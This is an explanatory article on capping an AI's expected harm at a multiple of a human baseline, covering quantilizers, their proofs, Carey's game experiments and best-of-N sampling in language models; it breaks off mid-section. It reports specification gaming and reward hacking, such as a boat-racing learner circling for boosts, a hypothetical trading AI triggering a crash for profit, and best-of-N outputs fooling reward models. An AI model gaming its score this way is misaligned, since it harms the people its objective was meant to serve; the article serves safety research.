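# Capping an AI's harm at a finite multiple of a human's, and why this is weaker than value alignment

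## What it means to cap an AI's harm relative to a human

A relative harm cap guarantees that the expected harm from an AI system is at most a fixed multiple of the expected harm from a human acting in its place. AI safety researchers have studied such caps since about 2015, mainly for cases where nobody can write down exactly what an AI should aim for. The cap limits only how far the AI's behaviour can depart from what people already do, and leaves any flaws in its goals uncorrected. The best-known design with such a guarantee is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the actions a human might take, whereas a conventional agent picks the single highest-scoring action.

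### The trouble with the highest score

Designers normally steer an AI with a score, such as profit for a trading program, points for a game-playing program, or approval ratings for a chatbot. The score rarely covers everything they care about. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, calls it a proxy objective, a rough approximation of what the designer intends. The approximation can work well for a long time, but it fails once the AI is good enough at raising the score to find actions the designers never considered.

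Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, illustrated the failure with a stock-market trader. The abstract of Taylor's paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* announcement, describes an AI tasked with making money on the market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose one available plan is to bet on falling prices and then set off a panic. The profit could exceed that of any honest trade, and the crash would not lower the AI's score, which measures only profit. An AI that always takes the top-scoring action would then choose this plan, even if it had no malice and was working as designed.

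In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general reason. When a score depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimizes it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Pushing one of those variables to its limit often raises the score a little. For the trader, the score is the account balance, and the stability of the market is one of the variables left out.

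Most failures of this sort have so far been comic. Carey lists a learner in the boat-racing game Coastrunners that kept circling to hit one boost instead of finishing the race, and simulated creatures bred for walking speed that grew large legs and fell over. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) grant that most known cases are benign and ask what happens as the AI grows more capable. In their model, a designer has true preferences over outcomes, and an AI that knows its environment well maximizes a proxy that carries limited information about those preferences. They prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed proxy that scores outcomes alone leads to catastrophic results, meaning results below a safety threshold that is no higher than what an agent acting in complete ignorance would achieve.

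An unskilled AI can produce a better outcome than a highly skilled one. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary score may rearrange the whole world to raise it. The danger in this model comes from competence, and removing it by improving the score would take an impractically large amount of information from the designer. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount works better, since it averts the catastrophe and still yields something valuable. These are theorems about a model, and one can dispute how well its conditions fit any real system, but they explain why someone might stop trying to perfect the score and look for ways to restrain the AI's pursuit of it.

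Taylor and colleagues call these strategies value specification and error tolerance, labels from earlier work at MIRI. Value specification means trying to write or teach the right objective. Error tolerance means trying to build systems that avoid large side effects even when the objective is somewhat wrong. Relative harm caps are a form of error tolerance.

### The parts of the definition

Suppose an AI chooses the morning route for a delivery company's van. An *action* is one of the things the AI could do at a decision, and it may be as small as a keystroke or as large as a plan for the next year. In this example, the three possible actions are taking the motorway, the ring road, or a short cut past a school.

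A *probability distribution* gives each action a chance, with the chances adding up to one. For example, the company's regular driver takes the motorway on 70 mornings in 100, the ring road on 25 and the school street on 5. An *expected value* is an average in which each outcome is weighted by its chance. If the routes take 40, 44 and 30 minutes, the driver's expected journey time is 0.70 × 40 + 0.25 × 44 + 0.05 × 30, or 40.5 minutes.

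The company's *proxy objective* is speed, so a route that takes fewer minutes scores better. The company also cares about the children outside the school, but the score does not include them. A *cost function* represents this concern by assigning each action a harm of zero or more. In this example, the motorway and the ring road have a harm of 0 and the school street has a harm of 100, in arbitrary units. Because harm is never negative, a cost function does not record the good an action does.

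This example gives the cost function explicitly, but in the main theorems on relative caps, neither the AI nor its designers know it. Designers who could list every harm would simply subtract the harms from the score instead. A useful cap therefore has to hold whatever the true cost function is.

The last ingredient is the *human baseline*, the probability distribution over actions that a chosen human, or group of humans, would take in the AI's place. For the van it is the regular driver's split of 70, 25 and 5. Now the cap itself fits on one line. Write c(a) for the harm of action a, and m for the fixed number, the *multiple*:

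$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{AI}}[c(a)] \;\le\; m \times \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{human baseline}}[c(a)]$$

In words, the expected harm when the AI chooses the action is at most m times the expected harm when the human chooses it.

The regular driver's expected harm is 0.05 × 100, or 5 per morning. An AI that minimizes only travel time takes the school street every morning, so its expected harm is 100, twenty times the driver's. A cap with m = 10 rules that out because it limits expected harm to 50. But the AI could still drive past the school every other morning and stay within the cap.

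The cap is most useful for actions that people almost never take. Suppose there is a fourth route, straight across a crowded pedestrian square, that is quicker than all the others, and human drivers use it on one morning in a million. Under a cap of ten that holds for every cost function, the AI can use it on at most ten mornings in a million. This limit applies even if nobody thought of the square beforehand or marked it as dangerous. Similarly, an ordinary human trader hardly ever sets off a stock-market crash, so an AI trader under such a cap would hardly ever do so either, however profitable the crash.

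### What a multiple of ten permits

The same formula applies to the probability of a particular bad event. If every outcome with an accident is assigned a harm of 1 and every other outcome a harm of 0, the expected harm is the probability of an accident. If a human driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident on a journey, a multiple of 10 allows the AI a chance of up to 1 in 1,000.

A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of the human baseline has a multiple of ten, and one that samples from the top hundredth has a multiple of 100. If the human driver has an accident on one journey in 10,000, a multiple of 100 permits an accident on one journey in a hundred. A multiple of 10,000 permits an accident on every journey, which is no restriction. The multiple therefore means little without the baseline. A negligible risk may still be negligible when multiplied by 100, but a serious risk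 becomes more serious even when only doubled. The cap is an upper limit, so an AI under a cap of ten may well turn out safer than the human.

An absolute cap limits the probability or size of harm without comparing it to a human's, as in "no more than one accident in 100,000 journeys". A relative cap depends on the human chosen as the baseline, so it allows more harm if that human drives drunk than if they drive carefully.

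A relative cap doesn't guarantee that the AI will do no harm, since even with m = 1 it may cause as much expected harm as the human does. Taylor and colleagues had a much stronger kind of guarantee in mind for safety-critical systems, under which a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period.

A relative cap differs from value alignment more in kind than in strength. An AI is value-aligned when its goals match what the relevant people want, or what is good, so that pursuing them turns out well. An AI under a relative cap may have a badly incomplete goal, and the cap does not ensure that it will do anything useful.

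### Where the idea came from

The simplest way to restrain a maximizer is to tell it to stop at "good enough", which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Taylor and colleagues explain that this fails because a threshold on the score does not make extreme plans any less likely to come up. If a clever system is asked for at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many paper clips as is physically possible. That plan meets the threshold, so the restraint has to come from somewhere else.

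Taylor based the restraint on ordinary behaviour, first in a forum post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, about a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom after studying burritos that people have made. Many arrangements of atoms might pass a formal test for being a burrito and still be poisonous, or worse. Taylor proposed comparing the machine's distribution over burritos with the distribution of burritos people make, and finding the burrito whose probability the machine raises by the largest factor. If that factor is small, the expected cost of a burrito from the machine is not much higher than that of one made by people, for any cost function with no negative values.

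The post that applied this idea to agents followed on 28 September 2015, according to LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, and Taylor presented the paper on quantilizers at an AAAI-16 conference workshop the next year. In its announcement, MIRI described the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, in which the score provides direction and the human baseline provides predictability. MIRI also conceded that the method "is not a magic bullet", since it depends heavily on the choice of baseline and behaves poorly in repeated games. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

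In a second line of work, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, defined an idealized agent that considers several plausible models of the world and picks the plan with the best worst case across them. The agent tends to defer to a trusted human mentor when it judges that the mentor might do considerably better. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the agent's models, a pessimistic enough agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before. This guarantee does not require the designers to specify which events are bad.

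Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, extended the approach to an imitator, a model trained to predict and reproduce what a human demonstrator would do. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its most credible models of the demonstrator. When the models' predictions differ, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the human with the remaining probability. As a result, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. However, the upper bound on the imitator's probability shrinks far more slowly than the demonstrator's probability, so the bound is not a fixed multiple, and this relative guarantee is looser than the formula above.

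Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers of the leading language models already use a similar method, training them to earn reward while penalizing them for straying from a reference model that merely predicts text. They consider quantilization closely related to this practice. They mainly warn that the penalty can fail when the reference model only imitates trusted humans, and they propose replacing the rule in their title with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

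Humans are an appealing standard of comparison because they have a good record on the very worst outcomes. In 2025 Cohen and Hutter argued in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did, so an AI that behaved otherwise would be a very poor imitator. But this argument applies to close imitation, and a system built to outperform people has to depart from them somewhere. An early reader also objected, in a comment under the burrito post, that a limit on losses doesn't limit how much worse than an ordinary actor the system may do overall, because it can also fail to produce the good that the ordinary actor would have produced.

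These doubts raise two questions about any relative harm cap. What would an AI with good values provide that the cap does not? And when the harm is a catastrophe, is a finite multiple of the human risk small enough?

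## How sampling from likely human actions caps expected harm

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the human baseline. The fraction is measured by probability, so an action that people take often fills more of it than one they take rarely. A relative harm cap with m = 1/q follows from this rule in a few lines of algebra. The rule also achieves the highest proxy score possible under that cap.

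### The procedure, step by step

Take the delivery van again. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses a route as follows:

1. Rank the routes by speed: school street (30 minutes), motorway (40), ring road (44).
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the driver's probabilities until the total reaches 0.1. The school street supplies 0.05. The motorway could supply 0.70, but the total needs only another 0.05.
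3. Divide each share by 0.1, so that the shares add up to one. The school street and the motorway now have 0.5 each, and the ring road has nothing.
4. Draw a route at random with these probabilities.

This AI averages 35 minutes, compared with the driver's 40.5. It passes the school every other morning, so its expected harm is 50, ten times the driver's 5. With q = 0.5, it would use the school street one morning in ten, for an expected harm of 10 and an average of 39 minutes. With q = 0.05, the school street makes up the whole fraction, so the quantilizer always takes it, just as a maximizer would.

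For the exact definition, write h(a) for the probability that the human takes action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Going down the ranking from the best score, let b be the action at which the running total of h first reaches q. In the van example b is the motorway. The definition, as Carey gives it in slightly different notation, is then:

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} h(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above } b \\[4pt] 1 - \sum_{a' \text{ above } b} h(a')/q & \text{if } a = b \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below } b \end{cases}$$

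Definitions differ slightly in how they treat actions with equal scores, but the cap holds under both of the following versions. Carey puts tied actions in an arbitrary order, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to how likely each is under the baseline.

At q = 1, the quantilizer copies the human baseline. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions the human has some chance of taking.

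### Why the cap holds

We first show that no action gets more than 1/q times its baseline probability. This holds by definition for actions above the boundary action b, and actions below b get zero probability. The boundary action gets the remaining probability, which is at most h(b)/q because the baseline probabilities of b and everything above it add up to at least q.

Now take any cost function c. Because c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides of Q(a) ≤ h(a)/q by it keeps the inequality intact, and adding up over all actions gives the cap:

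$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a h(a)\,c(a)$$

The left side is the AI's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the human's. The proof does not depend on the proxy objective, so the cap would hold even if a saboteur rewrote that objective to favour the most destructive actions available.

The cap also helps with an old worry, recalled by MIRI, that a satisficer could easily get a good enough result by building a maximizer to do the work. Building a maximizer is itself an action, so if the human would do it with a probability of one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does it with a probability of at most ten in a million. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own decision rule when it improves itself or builds other agents. The cap makes such delegation rare where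 humans rarely delegate, but it offers little protection if the humans in the baseline build powerful AI systems for a living.

### Why no other rule scores higher under the same cap

Taylor also proved the converse. If an AI's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human's for every cost function, then the AI's probability of taking any action is at most 1/q times that action's baseline probability.

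Suppose an AI breaks that limit for some action a\*, so that its probability P(a\*) is greater than h(a\*)/q. Taylor then constructs a cost function that gives a\* a cost of 1/h(a\*) and every other action a cost of zero. The human's expected cost is h(a\*) × 1/h(a\*), which is 1. The AI's expected cost is P(a\*)/h(a\*), which is more than 1/q. The AI therefore breaks the cap for this cost function, which nobody can rule out because the true cost function is unknown.

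If the human would never take a\*, any harm from a\* adds to the AI's total but not to the human's, so no finite multiple can bound it.

A cap that covers every cost function is therefore equivalent to a limit on the ratio between the AI's probability of taking an action and the human's. If the human takes action a with probability h(a), the AI can take it with probability at most h(a)/q. To maximize its expected score, the AI should give the top-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. This is exactly the quantilizer's allocation. Any other allocation gives some probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its limit, so moving probability from the worse to the better would raise the expected score.

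This also explains why a quantilizer chooses at random. Carey points out that there can be no guarantee if the AI instead takes the single action with the best score, even when the score includes a bonus for human-like behaviour. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, the human's chance of choosing any one exact angle is zero. If the AI always chooses one exact angle, the ratio of its probability to the human's is unlimited, and that angle might cause all the hidden harm.

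The result assumes that the designers know nothing about harm except that it is never negative. If they know that certain plans are dangerous, they can exclude them and do better than a plain quantilizer.

### A thousand plans, one of them disastrous

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans for a task. One plan does 1,000,000 units of harm and the rest do none. The plans' proxy scores are evenly spaced from 1 to 1,000, and the harmful plan has the highest score.

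| Who chooses | Plans in play | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 100 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 950.5 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 995.5 |
| Maximizer | 1 | Certain | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The 0.01-quantilizer's expected harm is a hundred times the human's and a tenth of the maximizer's. Moving from the human to the 0.1-quantilizer multiplies expected harm by ten and adds 450 points to the score. Moving from there to the 0.01-quantilizer multiplies expected harm by ten again but adds only 45 points. The gains would shrink more slowly if a few rare plans scored far above all the others.

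The risk also depends on where the harmful plan ranks. If it ranked fifth, a maximizer would never pick it, but the 0.01-quantilizer would still pick it one time in ten. If it ranked eleventh or lower, the 0.01-quantilizer would never pick it either. The cap covers the worst case, so for any particular ranking a quantilizer may cause much less expected harm than the cap allows, though occasionally more than a maximizer would.

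*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, even if you can't vouch for any single apple. But a quantilizer picks from a smaller heap, which may still contain the rotten one. *Embedded Agency* objects to having a risk setting at all, because tightening the selection seems to improve performance while the risk grows, "until (possibly sudden) failure". In the example, a designer who watched only the score would see it improve steadily down the table. Even with the 0.01-quantilizer, nine trials out of ten would go well.

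### When the effects left out of the score can also be good

Cost functions record only harm, but Carey asks what happens when the effects missing from the score can also be good. Carey's framework treats an AI's true performance as its proxy score plus a hidden effect that varies by action. The designers don't know the hidden effects, but they assume the human demonstrates the task decently, so the hidden effect, averaged over the human baseline, is no worse than a loss of k. The reasoning is that a teacher may forget to mention something important but ought to show it in practice. Carey then compares strategies by the performance each can guarantee under that assumption.

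When hidden effects can only be bad, the quantilizer gives the best guarantee, which is its expected proxy score minus k/q. The right q depends on how much there is to gain. Suppose the scores are evenly spaced, as in the table, and measured in the same units as harm, and k = 1. Copying the human guarantees 499.5, a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 940.5, and a 0.01-quantilizer guarantees 895.5, so the 0.1-quantilizer is the best of the three. But if k = 1,000, which is the human's expected harm in the example, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only that the expected loss is at most about 9,050, and copying the human is safer.

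Carey's theorem also allows for hidden benefits up to some ceiling. These weaken the guarantee because beneficial actions can offset harmful ones in the human's average, but the quantilizer may exclude the beneficial ones. For example, a human might choose among ten equally likely actions. Nine carry a hidden benefit of 5 and one a hidden harm of 55, so the human's average hidden effect is a loss of 1. A 0.1-quantilizer whose score favours the harmful action always takes it and loses 55. Without hidden benefits, an average loss of 1 would limit that action's harm to 10.

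**If losses are bounded but benefits are not**, either optimizing or imitating gives the best guarantee. Suppose no action can lose more than 20 and the best available proxy score is 100. A maximizer then guarantees at least 80. If the human averages a proxy score of 60 with k = 5, imitation guarantees 55. If the possible loss were 1,000, the maximizer could guarantee only −900, and imitation would be better. A quantilizer's guarantee is weaker than the better of these two because it gives up some human actions completely, and all the hidden benefits may lie in those. It can then suffer the full loss on whatever it does choose, just as a maximizer can, but with a lower proxy score to offset the loss.

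**If effects have no limit in either direction**, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes at least one action more often than the human does and another less often. If the first has a hidden harm and the second has a hidden benefit that exactly offsets it for the human, the AI is left with a net loss, which grows without limit as both effects are scaled up. With q = 0.5, for instance, the van quantilizer doubles its use of the school street and abandons the ring road. If the ring road's hidden benefits had been offsetting the harm at the school, the company would have twice the harm and none of the benefit.

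The relative harm cap holds in all three cases if one counts only the harms. It doesn't guarantee anything about the overall result, because the human's harms may be huge and offset by equally huge benefits. An AI doing a narrow, well-understood job may fit the first case, but one whose decisions affect whole economies is hard to place in any but the third.

### The experiments of 2019

Carey also tried quantilization on three simple games. People played each game, and Carey ranked the recordings by a deliberately flawed proxy score. Carey then trained neural networks as quantilizers, each imitating only a top-ranked fraction of the recordings, from the top half down to the top hundredth. For comparison, Carey trained an imitator on all the recordings and an optimizer to maximize the proxy directly.

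| Game | Recordings | Proxy score | What the optimizer did | Quantilizer against imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Clearly better, at q = 0.01 only |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want | Somewhat worse |

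The quantilizers beat the optimizers in all three games, but so did imitation alone. Quantilization clearly improved on imitation only in Hopper, where human players who leaned further forward also tended to do better on the true score. Copying the top recordings there meant copying better players.

The results don't match the theory very well. The theorem's guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, the one game where the hidden effect could only be bad, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey notes that the networks saw only a sample of human play and only approximated the quantilizer's distribution. The samples were also small, since the top 1% of the recordings comes to about 38 games of Hopper and only 4 of Video Pinball.

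### Best-of-N sampling in language models

For most real tasks nobody can list every action with its probability, so a practical system has to work from samples. The usual method with language models is best-of-N sampling. A reference model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model trained to predict their quality scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The reference model stands in for the human baseline, so the cap limits harm relative to that model, and relative to humans only as far as the model resembles them.

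Best-of-N obeys a cap with m = N. An answer can win only if it turns up among the N draws, and each draw produces it with its baseline probability. So its chance of winning is at most N times that probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact figure, assuming no two answers have the same score:

$$P(a) = F(a)^N - F^-(a)^N$$

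Here F(a) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Answer a wins when all N draws score no higher than a, unless they all score lower. In the thousand-plan example with N = 100, the harmful plan wins with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the expected harm is about 95,000, just under the limit of 100,000.

Under the same cap on expected harm, a quantilizer outscores the reference model more often than best-of-N sampling does. Choosing the best of ten answers and drawing at random from the top tenth both cap expected harm at ten times the reference model's. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-N answer beats a fresh answer from the reference model, by the reward model's score, at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 91% for N = 10. An answer drawn from the top tenth wins 95% of the time, by a formula in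 *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026).

Sriraman and Block wanted a version of best-of-N that would not get worse as N grows, and they derived a quantilizer with q = 1/M. In practice, the system draws N answers and picks one at random from the best N/M. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, it picks from the top 100. Each draw in the top 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so no answer can come up more than ten times as often as it does under the reference model. More draws bring the procedure closer to an exact quantilizer without changing this limit. In ordinary best-of-N, N controls both how hard the system searches and how far it may depart from the reference model.

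That double role causes trouble in practice. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N can first improve and then deteriorate as N rises. More draws make it likelier that a good answer is in the pool, but they also give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. The part of their error bound due to overrating grows with the square root of N. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with N up to 512:

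| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

None of this violates the cap. On BigBench-Hard, the model was wrong at least 82.7% of the time at every N, so even a multiple of two would allow it to be wrong every time.

True quality does not always decline as N grows. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that under fairly broad conditions it either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, so developers can look for the turning point and stop there. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, state the condition in terms of a curve that plots the average true quality of answers against their rank by score. If that curve has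 a single peak, so does the performance of best-of-N, and if the curve never turns down, neither does the performance.

The result of best-of-N therefore depends on the few highest-scoring answers. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat this as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Wrong answers can win even when they score lower on average, if their scores vary enough. Gui and colleagues reach a similar result for errors in the reward model. More draws keep helping if large errors are extremely rare, as when errors follow a bell curve whose width is the same for good and bad answers. If large errors are common enough, best-of-N eventually does no better than a random answer.

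On public collections of answers, Gui and colleagues found few such failures, all in code generation. These collections held only 32 answers per prompt, so they could not reveal a decline that begins at a larger N, and the result is less encouraging than it seems beside those of Yu and colleagues. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, Gui and colleagues found a clear decline. One reward model, given the answers without the questions, did best at N = 4 and had lost about six percentage points of accuracy by N = 256.

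The method of Huang and colleagues, like the quantilizer, keeps the probability ratio below a limit that doesn't grow with N. Yu and colleagues consider such limits too conservative, because they hold back good unusual answers along with those that only fool the reward model. Their method instead lowers the score of each answer that looks unlike the model's typical output, which raised accuracy at N = 512 to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever developers can tune N, because with the right N it is already close to optimal at producing answers that people prefer.

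Tuning N only works if the tests can reveal the problem. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of answers has almost no effect until N approaches 1/δ. If the worst behaviour is confined to the top thousandth of answers, a system will show it about 1% of the time at N = 10 and 63% of the time at N = 1,000.

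## Which human and which harms the cap refers to

The cap on a quantilizer's harm holds for every cost function and every human baseline, but the protection it gives varies with both. Ten times the harm a human would cause could be minor or catastrophic, depending on who the human is and what counts as harm.

### Harm as a shortfall

Taylor suggested comparing each action with doing nothing. Let V be the true value of what happens, by the designers' real preferences, and let 𝔼 be the average over everything uncertain. The harm of action a is then:

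$$c(a) = \max\{0,\; \mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{do nothing}] - \mathbb{E}[V \mid a]\}$$

If doing nothing has an expected value of 50, an action worth 30 has a harm of 20, and an action worth 90 has a harm of zero. The maximum keeps harm from going negative, which the proof of the cap requires.

Doing nothing is a sensible reference point for a program that sits idle until someone asks it a question, but a poor one for a car at motorway speed. If nobody steers, the car will probably hit something, so steering it into a ditch counts as harmless because it is better than doing nothing.

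Taylor's formula also averages before it compares, which can hide harm to particular people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare first and average afterwards. They start from a common view in philosophy, that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. For each way things could turn out, they work out how the same person would have fared if the agent had taken a chosen *default action*, and they count any loss. With U for how well off the person is, the expected harm is:

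$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{a}\}\big]$$

Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, which is better than doing nothing, so both have zero harm by Taylor's formula. By the second formula, with no treatment as the default, only the second treatment is harmful. Half of the patients it kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient. Its expected benefit is 0.4 lives saved per patient, compared with 0.3 for the first treatment. They prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain over the default, which here is 0.3 for both treatments.

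Suppose doctors give the second treatment to one patient in ten and the first to the rest, and an AI under a cap of ten gives everyone the second. By the case-by-case definition, the doctors' expected harm is 0.01 deaths per patient and the AI's is 0.1, right at the limit. By Taylor's definition, neither causes any harm. The AI stays within the cap under both definitions, but the extra deaths would show up only under the case-by-case one.

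The case-by-case definition still needs a default. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has failed to do him a favour. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she has harmed him. Richens and colleagues handle this by changing the default from keeping the clubs to handing them over. They offer no general method for choosing a default, and they compare the choice to picking the control group in a drug trial.

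For the multiple to allow the AI any harm, the default has to be something other than this human's own behaviour. If the default were whatever the human would have done, a human who always acts the same way would cause zero harm by definition, and any multiple of that harm would also be zero. The AI could then never leave anyone worse off than the human would have, however much good it did elsewhere.

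### The butterfly-effect objection

Taylor also raised the problem that a trivial act can change who meets whom, and so change the distant future for better or worse. If most ordinary acts have such huge effects, the human baseline already includes a great deal of harm, offset by an equally great benefit. An AI might cause that much harm without the benefit.

Suppose a person is equally likely to send any of 1,000 versions of an email. Through long chains of accidents, half of the versions eventually make the world better by 1,000,000 units and half make it worse by the same amount. The person's average effect is zero, but a cost function counts only harm, so the person's expected harm is 500,000. A cap of ten times that is 5,000,000, five times the damage the worst email can do, so the cap rules out none of them.

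A 0.1-quantilizer would choose among the 100 emails with the highest proxy scores. If the scores are unrelated to the distant effects, about half of those emails are good and half bad, and the expected net harm is zero. But if high scores tend to go with bad effects, all 100 emails could be bad, for an expected loss of 1,000,000 with no offsetting benefit. This is an example of Carey's case in which hidden effects have no limit in either direction.

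How much the objection matters depends on whose knowledge is used to compute the averages. No human can foresee where an email will lead in a century, so by a human's estimate the distant good and bad effects of each version cancel out, and Taylor's formula gives a harm near zero. They don't cancel for an observer who can predict which emails end badly, and Taylor had in mind a superintelligence that could. Under the case-by-case definition, nearly every act has a large expected harm even when no one can predict anything, because sending an email instead of taking the default leaves some people worse off than they would have been.

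One remedy is to count fewer effects. Richens and colleagues have a version of their definition that counts only harm along chosen causal paths, so it can leave out effects that pass through other people's later decisions. In the email example, this would remove many of the butterfly effects and bring the human's harm down to an ordinary level. But it would also leave out a war that an AI started by persuading a general.

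### Choosing the human

A baseline drawn from the whole population includes its worst members. Suppose one driver in 100 is drunk and has an accident on one journey in 100, while the others are sober and have an accident on one journey in 10,000. The average driver then has an accident about once in 5,000 journeys. Capping an AI at one times the average driver's accident rate therefore allows it about twice the rate of a sober driver.

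Limiting the baseline to careful experts excludes drunk drivers, but careful experts also tend to agree with each other, which leaves an AI fewer options. Expertise can also raise some risks. A virologist has a better chance of making a dangerous virus than the average person, who has almost none, however hard they try.

The cap for a personal assistant might use the assistant's user as the baseline, since the user already runs their own affairs and bears most of the consequences. The cap then allows a multiple of the harm caused by the user's bad habits. If the user gambles away their salary one month in ten, a cap of ten allows the AI to gamble it away every month.

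A single user also creates a **prediction problem**. Suppose a very accurate model of the user gives 99% probability to one action. All the other actions share the remaining 1%, and a cap of ten allows the AI to take them at most 10% of the time. In general, if the model gives probability p to the likeliest action, a quantilizer can depart from that action with probability at most

$$\frac{1-p}{q}$$

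With q = 0.1 and p = 0.999, the AI must copy the user at least 99% of the time. If the model predicts the user perfectly, the AI can only copy. A less accurate model leaves the AI more room to act differently, but much of that room comes from the model's uncertainty about the user and may include things the user would never do.

People discussing the problem online have suggested putting some randomness back. Much of what a person does depends on what happened to come to mind, so one could ask the model what the user would do if the options came in a different order, or if the room were slightly warmer, and combine the answers. This works less well when the changed detail matters to the decision, as temperature does when someone is deciding whether to wear a jacket. Another suggestion is that the user deliberately choose at random, but that requires listing good options in advance, which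 is part of what the AI is for.

Using a group of people as the baseline avoids the difficulty, because 1,000 people will often do different things even if each is perfectly predictable, and an AI can choose among those things. The drawback is that the baseline also includes each member's worst ideas. A group of competent people who disagree for ordinary reasons is probably the best compromise, although someone still has to choose the members.

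The cap assumes that a human could be in the AI's place, but no person has ever controlled every traffic light in a country second by second, or answered a million people at once. Designers could choose as the baseline a person with a year to think about each decision, a committee, or a person working at normal speed while most of the lights go unattended. These baselines have different levels of harm, and nobody has records of how people behave when they have a year for each decision.

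### Standards other than human behaviour

Impact measures, another family of safety proposals, compare the AI's effects with what would have happened had it done nothing, so they don't require choosing a human. *Relative reachability* penalizes an AI for making situations harder to reach than they would have been. An AI that breaks a vase is penalized because no later action can restore the vase. *Attainable utility preservation* instead penalizes changes in the AI's own ability to achieve a range of other goals, so it also penalizes an AI for gaining money or power that it doesn't need.

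A human baseline and an inaction baseline treat ordinary work differently. A human van driver burns fuel and hands over parcels every day, so an AI that does the same stays close to the human baseline. Compared with inaction, every delivery is a change and may incur a penalty, which the designers have to set low enough to allow deliveries and high enough to prevent anything worse. But a human baseline includes irreversible things that people do routinely, such as felling old trees, which an inaction baseline would discourage. Impact measures also limit certain kinds of change, harmful or not, so they don't by themselves quantify harm.

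A third approach promises to do at least as well as whatever is in charge now. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider a company or hospital that has records from its current policy and wants a better one without the risk of ending up with a worse one. From the records they build a model of how the world responds to actions, with a known limit on the model's error. They then look for the policy π whose advantage over the current policy π_B is largest in the worst case, across every version of the world w that fits within that limit:

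$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{w}\; \big(\text{return}(\pi, w) - \text{return}(\pi_B, w)\big)$$

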